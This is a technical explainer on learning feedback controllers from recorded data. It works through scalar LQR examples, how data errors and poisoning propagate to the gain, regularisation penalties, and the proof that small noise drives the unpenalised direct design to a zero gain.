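# Why controllers learned from data are sensitive to that data, and how regularisation protects them against destabilisation

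## Learning a controller from recorded data

A feedback controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. Cruise control, for example, measures a car's speed and sets the throttle. Engineers have mostly derived such rules from mathematical models based on the laws of physics. Data-driven control instead computes the controller from a record of how the system responded to past inputs. According to *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019), researchers often trace the field back to Ziegler and Nichols's work on tuning PID controllers, and interest has surged again in recent years.

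Errors in the recorded data carry over into the controller. In ordinary statistics, a bad data point makes an estimate somewhat wrong, but in control it can produce a rule that drives the system away from where it should be, faster and faster, for as long as the rule is in use.

### The system, the gain and stability

Most of the exact results concern linear systems that move in discrete time steps:

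x⁺ = Ax + Bu

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers that describes the system now, such as the levels in a set of tanks. The input u is a list of m numbers that the controller chooses, and x⁺ is the state one step later. The matrices A and B are fixed but unknown to the designer. The controller is a matrix K, the feedback gain, which sets u = Kx. Substituting this into the equation gives x⁺ = (A+BK)x, so the matrix A+BK describes the closed loop, meaning the physical system together with its controller.

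In a system with one state, one input, a = 1.2 and b = 1, the state grows by a fifth at every step without control, so a deviation of 1 becomes about 6 after ten steps and 38 after twenty. A gain of K = −1.2 makes the closed loop 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, which removes any deviation in one step. K = −0.7 makes it 0.5, which halves the deviation at each step. The closed loop is stable when 1.2 + K lies between −1 and 1, so K must lie between −2.2 and −0.2. A gain of −0.1 is too weak to stop the growth, and a gain of −2.3 is so strong that the state overshoots zero by more than the original deviation and swings back and forth with growing size.

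With several states, closed-loop stability depends on the eigenvalues of A+BK instead of that one number. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales the state along some direction at each step (a complex eigenvalue also rotates it). The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues, and the closed loop is stable when ρ(A+BK) is below 1.

Many gains stabilise a system, so a designer needs a way to choose. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, picks the gain that minimises a weighted sum, over all future time, of squared states and squared inputs:

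J = Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)

The matrices Q and R set how heavily the cost penalises deviation relative to control effort. In the scalar example, with both weights at 1 and a starting deviation of 1, the best gain is about K = −0.79, which gives a cost of 1.95. The more aggressive gain K = −1.2 gives 2.44. The cost rises sharply near the edge of stability, reaching almost 11 at K = −0.25, which is still stable.

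### From the record to the gain

The designer first excites the system with varied inputs, often random ones, and records the data in three matrices with one column per time step. X holds the states, U the inputs, and Z the states that followed. Let Γ denote U stacked on top of X, and D all three matrices together. The designer computes K from D once, offline, and then installs it in the controller, which applies u = Kx. Sasahara (2025), in *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control*, compares these two phases to training and testing in machine learning.

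Exciting an unstable system is awkward because its state can diverge during the experiment. De Persis and Tesi (2019), in *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, point out that (m+1)n + m suitably varied samples are enough, so the experimenter knows in advance how long the system must run without feedback. For strongly unstable systems, they suggest adding the exciting signal on top of a crude controller that already keeps the state bounded.

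There are two ways to compute K from D. Indirect design first fits a model. Least squares gives the matrices that best fit Z, [B̂ Â] = ZΓ†, where Γ† is the right inverse of Γ. The designer then solves the LQR problem as if the fitted model were the true system, a step called certainty equivalence. As Rotulo, De Persis and Tesi (2019) observe in *Data-driven Linear Quadratic Regulation via Semidefinite Programming*, the fitting step doesn't take the control objective into account, and the control step makes no further use of the data.

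Direct design skips the model. It rests on a matrix G with one row per recorded sample, chosen so that

[K; I] = ΓG

where [K; I] is K stacked on the identity matrix. Each column of G is a set of weights for mixing the recorded samples. The equation requires the mixture to look like the controlled system in operation: the mixed states form the identity, and the mixed inputs are the ones K would apply to those states. If the data are clean, Z = AX + BU, which is the same as Z = [B A]Γ. Then

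A + BK = [B A][K; I] = [B A]ΓG = ZG

So the same weights, applied to the recorded next states, give the closed loop, and nobody has had to work out A or B.

A two-sample record from the scalar system illustrates this. The system starts at x = 1 with no input, and the next state is 1.2. The input u = 1 is then applied, and the next state is 2.44. To represent K = −0.7, the weights must combine the inputs 0 and 1 to give −0.7, and the states 1 and 1.2 to give 1. The weights 1.84 and −0.7 do this. Applied to the next states, they give 1.84 × 1.2 − 0.7 × 2.44 = 0.5, which matches the closed loop 1.2 − 0.7. With more samples than n + m, infinitely many G represent the same gain, and on clean data they all give the same closed loop.

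The LQR problem then becomes a search over G. One more matrix, P, measures how far the state spreads when a random disturbance of unit size hits it at every step. In the scalar case P is 1/(1 − c²) for a closed loop c, so it is 1 when c = 0, about 10 when c = 0.95, and has no finite value at c = 1. The direct design problem is

minimise tr(QP) + tr(KᵀRKP) subject to (ZG)P(ZG)ᵀ − P + I ⪯ 0, P ⪰ I and [K; I] = ΓG

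where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and "⪯ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The objective is the LQR cost again, in terms of spread. The first constraint can hold only if the closed loop ZG is stable, since otherwise no finite P is large enough. De Persis and Tesi showed that a change of variables turns this into a semidefinite program. That is an optimisation over matrices which is convex, so it has no false optima in which a solver could get stuck.

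On clean data, the method closely matches model-based control. De Persis and Tesi tested it on a simulated chemical reactor with four states and two inputs, using 15 random samples, and the gain matched the textbook model-based gain to about seven decimal places. Rotulo and colleagues ran a finite-horizon version on 1,000 random three-state systems, and its cost matched the model-based cost with an average error of the order of 10⁻⁷.

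Researchers disagree about whether direct or indirect design is better. According to *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design* (Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis, 2021), it is hard in indirect design to carry uncertainty about the data through the model-fitting step into the controller. Direct design avoids that step but is often more sensitive to inexact data, and making it robust reduces performance. Zeng, Bako and Ozay (2024) proved in *Noise Sensitivity of the Semidefinite Programs for Direct Data-Driven LQR* that even arbitrarily small noise can make the program above return a gain of zero.

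### When the data are rich enough

Neither route works on an uninformative record. If the input is zero and the system sits at rest throughout, D is all zeros and every A and B fit it. Recording a system that already runs under a fixed gain also fails, though less obviously. Every input is then the same multiple of the state, so the effects of the input and the state cannot be separated.

The exact requirement is that Γ has full row rank, n + m, so no row of U or X is a linear combination of the others. Van Waarde and colleagues proved in 2019 that clean data determine A and B uniquely in exactly this case. They also proved that LQR needs the same condition, apart from a pathological case in which the system is stable on its own and the best gain is zero. This somewhat weakens the case for the direct route, since data sufficient for direct LQR are also sufficient to identify the model.

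Stabilising a system can take less data than identifying it. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an unstable two-state system with a record of only two samples. Infinitely many models fit the record, but one gain gives all of them the same closed loop, with a spectral radius of 0.87. The paper also shows how a record can fall short. Suppose a scalar system starts at 0, receives the input 1 and moves to 1. The record fixes b = 1 but leaves a open, so a = 1 and a = −1 fit equally well. The first requires a negative gain and the second a positive one, so no single gain K stabilises both.

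In practice, how far Γ is from losing full rank matters as much as whether it has full rank. Zhang, Wang and Jungers (2026), in *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control*, stress that inverting ΓΓᵀ magnifies small numerical errors when Γ has full rank but is close to losing it. Some systems are hard to learn to control however the experiment is designed. For one-state systems, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control*, derived lower bounds on the expected error of a learned controller. These bounds rise steeply as b approaches 0 and a approaches 1, where the input has little effect on a state that hardly decays by itself. According to *Active Informativity* (2026), how best to choose inputs has been studied much less for noisy data than for noise-free data.

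### What can be wrong with a record

Process noise is a real disturbance to the system, such as a gust of wind. It adds an unknown term W to the dynamics, so that Z = AX + BU + W, and the sensors measure the disturbed state correctly. If the disturbances are random and average to zero, their effect on a least-squares fit shrinks as more data is recorded.

Measurement noise corrupts the readings but does not affect the system itself. It causes more trouble than process noise because each wrong reading enters the record twice, in Z as the outcome of one step and in X as the start of the next. Brändle and Allgöwer (2024) show in *A System Parametrization for Direct Data-Driven Analysis and Control with Error-in-Variables* that the errors in Z behave just like process noise. The errors in X instead cause a least-squares fit that ignores them to systematically underestimate the size of the parameters.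 In the scalar example, measurement noise with a tenth of the state's energy would pull the estimate of a from 1.2 towards 1.09, and a longer record would not correct this bias.

The effect of measurement noise depends on more than its size. De Persis and Tesi note that if each sensor error is A times the previous one, the corrupted record is still a valid record of the same system, and the error does no harm however large it is. Most published methods assume process noise only, which *Data-driven control of network systems* (2025) attributes to the strict conditions that measurement noise would require. One exception is *Direct Data Driven Control Using Noisy Measurements* (2025), which includes both kinds of noise in one LQR program.

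Finally, someone may change the data on purpose, which the security literature calls data poisoning. Sasahara studies this for direct LQR, where any entry of X, U and Z may be changed by at most ε. Such changes follow no statistical model, and they need not average out, because they can all push the gain in the same direction. They are therefore a useful worst-case test of a design even when nobody expects an attack. The term "data perturbation" covers all of these cases, random or deliberate, and ε is the size of the largest change to any entry.

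All of this concerns the data from which the controller is computed. Errors in what a finished controller sees are another matter, and for a linear system a much milder one. If K = −1.2 is already installed in the scalar example and the sensor is off by at most 0.01, the state ends up off by at most 0.012. The closed loop is still 0. But if an error in the training data had led the designer to install K = −0.1, the closed loop would be 1.1, and perfect sensors would not stop the state from growing. (The well-known attacks on image classifiers, in which a slight change to a picture flips the label, are of the other kind: they alter what a trained network sees.)

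### What regularisation does

Regularisation means adding a penalty to the design problem that discourages solutions which depend strongly on details of the data. The simplest case is a least-squares fit of one number θ to one sample, with a penalty of weight α on the size of θ:

minimise (z − θx)² + αθ², which gives θ = xz/(x² + α)

Suppose the designer knows that b = 1 but must learn a, whose true value is 1.2, from a single weak sample in which x = 0.1 with no input is followed by z = 0.12. The designer then sets K = −θ to cancel the estimate θ of a. Without a penalty, θ = 10z, so any error in z causes an error ten times as large in the gain. The closed loop stays stable as long as the error in z is smaller than 0.10 in magnitude.

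With α = 0.01, θ = 5z, which halves the sensitivity. The penalty also introduces bias, so even perfect data now give θ = 0.6 instead of 1.2, and a closed loop of 0.6 instead of 0. The closed loop now stays stable under much larger upward errors in z, up to 0.32. The limit for downward errors falls from 0.10 to 0.08, because the penalty pulls the gain towards zero, and an unstable system with zero gain stays unstable. Lower sensitivity therefore does not by itself mean a larger margin, which also depends on where the bias moves the design and on the direction of the errors.

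Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off, and accepting some bias often reduces the total error. He and colleagues illustrate it with a quantity known to lie between −1 and 1 and a single measurement with noise variance 0.5. Using the raw measurement as the estimate gives a total squared error over the interval of 1.0. Ignoring the measurement and always answering 0 gives 0.667. Shrinking the measurement towards the middle gives 0.392, close to the theoretical floor of 0.372. They also show that an estimate can beat the floor for some values of the unknown only by doing worse for others.

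Three penalties recur in data-driven LQR, each with its own weight:

- γ‖ΠG‖² is the certainty-equivalence penalty. The matrix Π = I − Γ†Γ picks out the part of G that has no effect on the gain and can only fit noise.
- η·tr(GPGᵀ) is the size penalty, which charges for large G so that errors in the data are multiplied by less.
- α times the squared size of the fitted model [B̂ Â] is the ridge penalty, also called Tikhonov regularisation, and the one-number example above is its smallest case.

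Increasing γ, η or α strengthens the penalty, and ε always measures the damage to the data. Papers use different letters. Dörfler and colleagues write λ for the weight called γ here, and Zhang and colleagues use γ for the ridge weight.

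## How an error in the data reaches the controlled system

A design method is a function that takes the data D and returns a gain K. The true system then turns K into a closed loop with spectral radius ρ(A+BK). For small errors, the chain rule describes the whole path:

dρ/dD = dρ/dK · dK/dD

In indirect design, the second factor is itself the product of two others, which are how much the model changes per unit change in the data and how much the gain changes per unit change in the model. Because the factors multiply, a single large one can make the whole design sensitive.

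### From the data to the model

An error ΔZ in the recorded next states shifts the least-squares model ZΓ† by ΔZΓ†. The spectral norm of Γ† is 1/σmin(Γ), where σmin(Γ), the smallest singular value of Γ, measures how far Γ is from losing full rank. The model error can therefore be up to 1/σmin(Γ) times as large as the data error.

For the scalar system with a = 1.2 and b = 1, suppose the designer sets K = −a/b from the fitted values, which gives a closed loop of 0 if the fit is exact. The designer records two transitions, one from state 1 with input 1 and one from state 2 with input 2.1. The true next states are 2.2 and 4.5, but the designer records the second as 4.6, an error of about 2%. Solving a + b = 2.2 and 2a + 2.1b = 4.6 gives a = 0.2 and b = 2. The gain is then −0.1 and the true closed loop is 1.1, which is unstable.

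Suppose the inputs had been 1 and −1. The next state in the second sample is then 1.4, and the same error turns it into 1.5. The fit gives a = 1.23 and b = 0.97, and the closed-loop value is about −0.08, close to what the designer wanted.

| Inputs | σmin(Γ) | Fitted a, b | K | True closed loop | Errors in the second next state that leave the loop stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2.1 | 0.031 | 0.2, 2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.031 to 0.083 |
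| 1 and −1 | 1.30 | 1.23, 0.97 | −1.28 | −0.08 | −2.5 to 0.94 |

In the first record the input nearly equals the state in both samples. The record therefore determines the sum a + b, which is 2.2 in both the true model and the wrong one, but it hardly separates a from b. Only the extra 0.1 of input in the second sample distinguishes them. That extra input should raise the next state by 0.1, but in the corrupted record it appears to raise it by 0.2, so the fit doubles b. On clean data both records give exactly K = −1.2, so the designer can't tell from the gain that the first record is more sensitive to errors. The designer can tell from σmin(Γ), which can be computed from the record alone.

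The factor 1/σmin(Γ) is an upper bound, and the actual amplification depends on the direction of the error. For the first record the bound is 32, and the error above moved the model by 14 times the error's size. Adding the same 0.1 to the first next state instead moves the model by 29 times the error's size. The fitted b is then −1, which has the wrong sign, and the closed loop is 4.5.

Errors in the recorded states and inputs affect the model error in two ways. If ΔΓ is the error in Γ, the model error becomes (ΔZ − [B A]ΔΓ)(Γ+ΔΓ)†. The true model [B A] multiplies ΔΓ, and the product adds to the error in Z. ΔΓ also changes the matrix that least squares inverts. An error as large as σmin(Γ) can make Γ lose full rank. In the first record, changes to the states and inputs with a total size of only 0.031 are enough to do this.

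### From the model to the gain

LQR computes its gain from a matrix V (P in most papers), for which xᵀVx is the lowest possible future cost from the state x. V solves the Riccati equation:

V = Q + AᵀVA − AᵀVB(R + BᵀVB)⁻¹BᵀVA, with K = −(R + BᵀVB)⁻¹BᵀVA

In the scalar example, V is the optimal cost, 1.95. Using LQR does not prevent the bad fit above from destabilising the system. From the fitted values a = 0.2 and b = 2, it computes K = −0.08, which gives a closed loop of 1.12.

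The step from model to gain is smooth, however. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, supposed that the fitted A and B are each off by at most δ and that V is then off by at most f(δ). With R scaled so that its smallest singular value is at least 1, they proved that

‖K̂ − K‖ ≤ 7M³f(δ), where M = 1 + max(‖A‖, ‖B‖, ‖V‖, ‖K‖)

Here K̂ is the gain from the fitted model, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They also derived two formulas for f, both proportional to δ when δ is small, so a small model error causes a proportionally small gain error. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) uses the same approach to show that every model within a certain distance of the true one has a unique stabilising solution.

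For the cost, the news is better still. The excess cost of a wrong gain is exactly

J(K̂) − J(K) = tr(P(K̂ − K)ᵀ(R + BᵀVB)(K̂ − K))

where P is the spread of the state under K̂. The gain error enters twice, so the excess grows with its square, and Mania and colleagues conclude that the excess cost grows with δ². In the scalar case the excess is 2.95 · P · (K̂ − K)², which explains why the cost rises so sharply near the edge of stability. The gain −0.25 is only a third further from the optimum than −1.2 is, but its spread is about 10 instead of 1, and its excess cost is 8.9 instead of 0.49. The quadratic rule holds only while P stays moderate, which means well away from the edge of stability.

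The guarantee therefore comes with a strict condition on δ. For the scalar system, the theorem guarantees a stable loop only if f(δ) is below about 0.0016, although the loop stays stable for any errors in a and b up to about 0.47. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier design by Dean and colleagues that explicitly allows for model error. The excess cost of that robust design grows in proportion to δ, which is worse than certainty equivalence when δ is tiny, but its guarantee covers larger errors, up to 0.066 in the scalar case. Mania and colleagues conclude that certainty equivalence performs better once the model is accurate and that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

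Newton, Balzano and Seiler (2026), in *A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations*, proved another bound on the change in V that is linear in the model error, under weaker assumptions about the weight Q. For the scalar system, their bound allows V to change by about 17,600 times a small error in a, b and the square root of Q, while the true factor is at most about 6. Such theorems establish that V changes continuously with the model, and they identify what makes it more sensitive (a slowly decaying closed loop, large matrices), but they are much too loose to certify a particular design.

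### From the gain to stability

To see how a change dK in the gain moves an eigenvalue λ of the closed loop, let v be the right eigenvector, so that (A+BK)v = λv, and w the left one, so that wᵀ(A+BK) = λwᵀ. Differentiate the first equation and multiply it from the left by wᵀ. The terms that contain the change in v cancel, as *A Tutorial on Matrix Perturbation Theory (using compact matrix notation)* (2020) shows for matrices in general, and what remains is

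dλ = wᵀB dK v / (wᵀv)

If λ is complex, only the part of dλ that points along λ changes λ's distance from zero. The formula requires a simple eigenvalue, meaning one that occurs only once. The spectral radius can also have a kink where two different eigenvalues share the largest magnitude.

A tiny change in K can move a closed-loop eigenvalue a long way if its left and right eigenvectors, w and v, are nearly perpendicular, because the denominator wᵀv is then small compared with their lengths. Suppose A has the rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 1.2), the input acts on the second state only, and K = (0, −0.8). The closed loop then has the rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.4), and its eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.4, are both well below 1. But for the larger eigenvalue v = (1, 0) and w = (1, 100), so it initially moves 100 times as far as the first entry of K. Raising that entry from 0 to 0.03 puts the eigenvalue exactly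 at 1, where the closed loop is no longer asymptotically stable.

The margin 1 − ρ is therefore an unreliable measure of safety when there is more than one state. A better measure uses h, the largest value of ‖(zI − (A+BK))⁻¹‖ over all complex z with |z| ≥ 1. Newton and colleagues prove that the loop stays stable under any change of the closed-loop matrix smaller than 0.5/h. In the example h is about 33, so the guarantee covers changes up to 0.015, half the size of the smallest change that destabilises the loop. Without the coupling of 10, the eigenvalues would be the same but h would be 2, and any change smaller than 0.5 would leave the loop stable.

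Control theorists call a feedback gain K fragile if small changes to K destabilise the loop. Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025), in *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, list several sources of such changes, including rounding in the computation, limited hardware precision and data poisoning. They measure fragility by the radius of the largest ball of stabilising gains around K. For a system in which A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and B is (0.5, 1), the gain −(1, 1) has a radius of 0.447. The radius is hard to compute in general, so they use a semidefinite program to find a lower bound, which is 0.333 for this gain. The gain −(0.667, 1.333) maximises the bound, raising it to 0.667.

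A gain's fragility does not depend on the method or data record that produced it, but its sensitivity to data does, and either can occur without the other. In the scalar system, K = −0.25 is fragile even if it comes from perfect data, because the loop is unstable at −0.2. K = −1.2 is the least fragile gain because it is in the middle of the stable range and tolerates changes of up to 1. Yet the ill-conditioned record yields this gain when it has no errors, and an error of 0.1 in one entry shifts the gain by 1.1.

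The two weaknesses occur together when the record is too poor to identify the system. Li and colleagues consider gains K that stabilise every system consistent with the record, and prove that such a gain loses this guarantee under arbitrarily small changes to K exactly when Γ lacks full rank. They call this extreme fragility. It occurs because the consistent systems then form an unbounded set, and any change in K, however slight, makes some system far out in the set unstable. The real system need not be close to instability. Li and colleagues also prove that any gain that stabilises one fixed system has a positive radius, but a designer who knows only the record cannot tell how large that radius is.

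### Differentiating a design that has no formula

For direct design, dK/dD is harder to compute because K comes from a semidefinite program instead of a formula. One could estimate it by changing each number in the record slightly and solving the program again. With three states, one input and eight samples, the record holds 56 numbers, so the usual two-sided difference requires 112 solutions.

Implicit differentiation avoids the repetition. At the optimum, the solution satisfies a set of equations, the optimality conditions, that also contain the data. If the data change slightly, the solution must change so that the equations still hold, and this requirement determines the derivative. The one-number ridge fit shows how it works. Its optimality condition is (x² + α)θ − xz = 0. Differentiating with respect to z gives (x² + α)dθ = x dz, so dθ/dz = x/(x² + α). With x = 0.1 and α = 0.01 this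 is the factor of 5 found earlier, and nobody had to fit θ a second time. In general, if the conditions read g(p, s) = 0 for data p and solution s, then

ds/dp = −(∂g/∂s)⁻¹ ∂g/∂p

provided that ∂g/∂s is invertible, as *On the Differentiability of the Solution to Convex Optimization Problems* (2018) sets out.

Sasahara applies this to the direct LQR program, with the certainty-equivalence penalty included. The unknowns are the optimal solution and a matrix of multipliers, Λ, which measures how strongly each constraint limits the solution. One of the standard conditions is tr(FΛ) = 0, where F is the matrix that the program requires to have no negative eigenvalues. Sasahara proves that this single equation leaves too few equations in the linear system for the derivative, so the system never has a unique solution. Sasahara therefore replaces the condition with FΛ = 0. The two conditions are equivalent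 when neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, but the second gives one equation per matrix entry. Solving the program once, and then one linear system, gives the derivative with respect to every entry of the data record. Sasahara uses this gradient to search for worst-case data changes.

On six benchmark systems with fewer than five states each, solving the program again for every entry took between 42 and 100 seconds per gradient. Implicit differentiation took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds with numerical estimates of the intermediate derivatives, and 0.38 to 0.48 seconds with exact formulas for them. The exact formulas need more memory, however. With ten states, ten inputs and ten samples, one of the intermediate matrices has 48 million entries.

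Sasahara shows only by numerical example that the enlarged linear system has a unique solution. The general methods for differentiating convex programs have a similar gap, because *Differentiating Through a Cone Program* (2019) and *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (2025) both assume that the program has one solution. Direct design without a penalty violates that assumption whenever the record has more than n + m samples, because many matrices G then represent the same gain. At points without a derivative, the linear system may have no inverse, and the software that *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019) describes then returns a least-squares substitute. A user who does not check whether the inverse exists can mistake the substitute for a true sensitivity.

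### How likely a random error is to destabilise the loop

The chain rule gives the effect of one particular error. Anguluri, Al Makdah and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Data-Driven Controllers for Linear Systems*, asked how likely a random error is to make the closed loop unstable. They treat any design method as a differentiable map from the recorded inputs and states to K, and assume that the gain from clean data stabilises the system. If the i-th recorded state value carries an error zᵢ, and Jᵢ is the derivative of K with respect to that value, the closed loop is approximately

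A + BK + Σ zᵢBJᵢ

Each corrupted entry adds its own matrix to the clean closed loop. For independent Gaussian errors with standard deviations σᵢ, they prove, using this approximation, that

P(unstable) ≤ 2n · exp(−(1 − ρ)² / (2vκ²))

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the clean loop, and v is the larger of the sizes of Σσᵢ²(BJᵢ)(BJᵢ)ᵀ and Σσᵢ²(BJᵢ)ᵀ(BJᵢ). κ measures how close the eigenvectors are to being linearly dependent. (The paper defines κ as the condition number of the closed-loop matrix, but the Bauer–Fike theorem, which the proof relies on, uses the condition number of the matrix of eigenvectors.) The bound therefore depends on the noise and the sensitivity of the design through v, on the distance to instability through ρ, and on the eigenvector effect from the two-state example through κ.

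The lower bound on the probability of instability uses the trace of the closed-loop matrix, which equals the sum of its n eigenvalues. If the trace exceeds n in magnitude, at least one eigenvalue must exceed 1 in magnitude, which makes the system unstable. Under the approximation, the trace is Gaussian, so the probability that its magnitude exceeds n has an exact formula. Instability therefore becomes almost certain as the number of entries with errors grows, provided their derivatives do not shrink.

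Anguluri and colleagues tested the bounds on a simple vehicle model with four states and two inputs. They recorded 2,000 state values from one 500-step experiment and added noise to 50 of them, chosen at random. They ran 10,000 trials at each noise level, and the lower bound stayed close to the simulated probability at every level. The upper bound was informative only for σ between about 0.0001 and 0.0015. Its formula can give values above 1, which place no limit on a probability.

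They also found that the largest BJᵢ shrinks as the record grows, so a fixed number of bad entries matters less in a longer record. This was a numerical result for one design method, averaged over 15 trials, and they left the proof to future work. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) reports the same pattern for a regularised nonlinear controller. Replacing one of N training samples changed the controller by roughly 1/N for N between 25 and 1,000, and the difference between the resulting trajectories after 40 steps shrank at the same rate.

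A long record gives less protection when every entry contains an error. If each of N entries has a derivative of magnitude about 1/N, independent random errors of typical size ε mostly cancel, and their combined effect is about ε/√N. But if every error has size ε and the same sign as its entry's derivative, the combined effect is about ε, however long the record is.

All of these results rest on a first-order approximation, which is inaccurate for the ill-conditioned scalar record. With an error e in the record's second next state, the true closed loop is 22e/(1 + 10e), but the approximation keeps only 22e. It therefore predicts instability once e passes 0.045 in either direction. The real limits are −0.031 and 0.083, so the approximation is too optimistic for negative errors and too pessimistic for positive ones. At e = −0.1 the fitted b is zero, so the gain does not exist. The approximation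 correctly predicts instability there, but it still gives a finite closed loop of −2.2.

These errors carry over to the probabilities. If e is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.03, the approximation gives a 13% chance of instability, while the true figure is 15%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the approximation gives 65% and the true figure is 58%. In a one-state system, the lower bound of Anguluri and colleagues equals the approximation, so at a standard deviation of 0.1 it exceeds the true probability.

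The approximation improves as the errors shrink if the design has a derivative at the clean data. Zeng, Bako and Ozay proved that arbitrarily small noise can send the gain of the unpenalised direct design to zero, so that design can lack such a derivative.

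## Why tiny noise can collapse a direct design

On clean data, the direct LQR program returns the best possible gain. Zeng and colleagues proved in December 2024 that when a long enough data record contains Gaussian noise, however small, the same program returns a gain of zero with probability one, regardless of the system. A gain of zero means no control, so an unstable system stays unstable.

The theorem concerns the basic program without penalties, which uses ZG as the closed loop. With noise W in the data, Z = AX + BU + W, so the true closed loop is (Z − W)G. The designer doesn't know W, and the program leaves it out. The resulting error, WG, is small if both W and G are small. But De Persis and Tesi (2020) pointed out in *Low-complexity Learning of Linear Quadratic Regulators from Noisy Data* that the program does not limit the size of G, so even a little noise may produce a controller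 that fails to stabilise the system.

### One error in three transitions

Take the scalar system with a = 1.2 and b = 1, and record three separate transitions: from state 1 with no input, from state 0 with input 1, and from state 1 with input 1. The true next states are 1.2, 1 and 2.2. Suppose the third is recorded as 2.21, an error of ε = 0.01, or about half a percent. The record is then

X = (1, 0, 1), U = (0, 1, 1), Z = (1.2, 1, 2.21)

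Adding the first two samples and subtracting the third (weights 1, 1, −1) cancels both the states (1 + 0 − 1) and the inputs (0 + 1 − 1). In a linear system the next states must then cancel too. They do in the clean data (1.2 + 1 − 2.2 = 0), but in the corrupted data the same combination gives −0.01.

Adding a multiple t of these weights to G therefore changes neither the gain UG nor the state XG, but it lowers ZG by 0.01t. The weights G = (1, 0, 0) represent K = 0 correctly, with a closed loop of 1.2. Adding 120 times (1, 1, −1) gives

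G = (121, 120, −120)

which still satisfies XG = 1 and UG = 0. But now ZG = 145.2 + 120 − 265.2 = 0. According to the program's arithmetic, doing nothing removes any deviation in one step. The true closed loop is still 1.2.

The factor of 120 is 1.2/0.01. For an error of size ε, the required weights are (1 + 1.2/ε, 1.2/ε, −1.2/ε), so they grow without limit as the error shrinks, while the computed loop and the gain both stay at 0.

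The discrepancy WG is 0.01 × (−120) = −1.2, which equals −a. In the program's arithmetic, the recording error acts as a second input that cancels the system's own growth. The design exploits noise by finding weights that turn an error into control effort, which the objective does not penalise. Random errors tend to cancel under fixed weights, but here the program chooses the weights after the errors have occurred, so averaging offers no protection.

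### Why the program prefers this solution

The objective is tr(QP) + tr(KᵀRKP), with the constraint P ⪰ I. In the scalar example with both weights at 1, the objective is P + K²P with P at least 1, so its value is at least 1. It equals 1 only when K = 0 and P = 1, and P = 1 requires a computed closed loop of 0.

On clean data these requirements conflict, because K = 0 leaves the loop at 1.2. The best compromise is the LQR gain of −0.79, at a cost of 1.95. With the error in the record, the computed loop is 1.2 + K − εt, where t is free, so any gain can be paired with any computed loop. The program no longer needs the input to reduce the computed loop, and it minimises the cost by choosing K = 0.

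The program then returns a cost of 1, but the lowest cost any controller can achieve on the real system is 1.95. The real cost of K = 0 is infinite.

### The general result

Zeng and colleagues assume that the system is controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other. The inputs and the process noise are independent Gaussian random numbers, the noise variance is any positive number, and Q and R are positive definite. If the record has at least

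T ≥ (m+n)(n+1) + n

samples, then every optimal solution of the program gives K = 0 with probability one.

The proof starts by treating the noise as an additional input:

x⁺ = Ax + [B I][u; w]

This is a noise-free system with m + n inputs, and it is controllable for any A and B because w acts directly on every state. Willems and colleagues' fundamental lemma shows that a sufficiently varied input to a controllable system gives a record in which states and inputs are linearly independent. Independent Gaussian numbers are sufficiently varied with probability one once T reaches the threshold. The stacked matrix of X, U and W then has full row rank, 2n + m. Since Z = AX + BU + W, replacing W with Z does not change the rank.

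Full row rank means that the weights can produce any combination of state, input and next state. In particular, the equations

XG = I, UG = 0, ZG = 0

have a solution. This solution has P = I and K = 0, and costs tr(Q). No feasible solution costs less, because P ⪰ I already forces tr(QP) to be at least tr(Q). Any solution that reaches this minimum must have P = I, which forces ZG = 0, and must spend nothing on inputs, which forces K = 0. The gain is therefore unique, although many matrices G produce it.

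The argument fails on clean data, because there Z = AX + BU and the three equations imply A = 0. If A is nonzero, the trivial solution is therefore impossible without noise, but even the slightest noise makes it optimal. So the theorem doesn't contradict the proof that the program is exact on clean data.

A result that holds with probability one can still have exceptions. If the first and third next states in the example are both 0.01 too high, the three transitions fit a linear system with a = 1.21 exactly. The weights (1, 1, −1) again give zero, and the program returns the correct gain for a = 1.21. Random noise almost never has such a pattern. Zeng and colleagues note that noise from any continuous distribution has the same effect as Gaussian noise if it is independent over time and of the input.

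### How much data it takes

With exactly n + m samples, G is unique for each gain, so the program has no freedom in choosing it. The two-sample record used earlier to represent K = −0.7 therefore cannot cause the collapse, although it can still be badly conditioned. In the scalar case, a third sample is enough to make the collapse possible. Zeng, Bako and Ozay proved the one-state result for T ≥ 3 in *Noise Sensitivity of Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Regulator by Semidefinite Programming* (American Control Conference, 2025), provided that the states and inputs are not proportional to each other. The general formula gives 5 samples in that case, which is sufficient but more than the minimum.

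With five states and two inputs, 7 suitable samples are enough to identify a noise-free system, the stacked matrix can have full rank from 12 samples, and the theorem applies from 47. The conference paper reports simulations of 100 random systems of this size, with 20 noisy records per system and 20 samples per record. Every simulation gave a gain of zero, although 20 samples is well below the theorem's threshold of 47.

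Collecting more data makes the trivial solution easier to reach. For a scalar system with noise of standard deviation σ, the smallest G that produces it has size roughly |a|/(σ√T). With a = 1.2 and σ = 0.01, that is about 17 for 50 samples and 1.7 for 5,000. For the same reason, Zeng and colleagues proved that the gain still tends to zero as the number of samples grows if the weight on the size penalty stays fixed.

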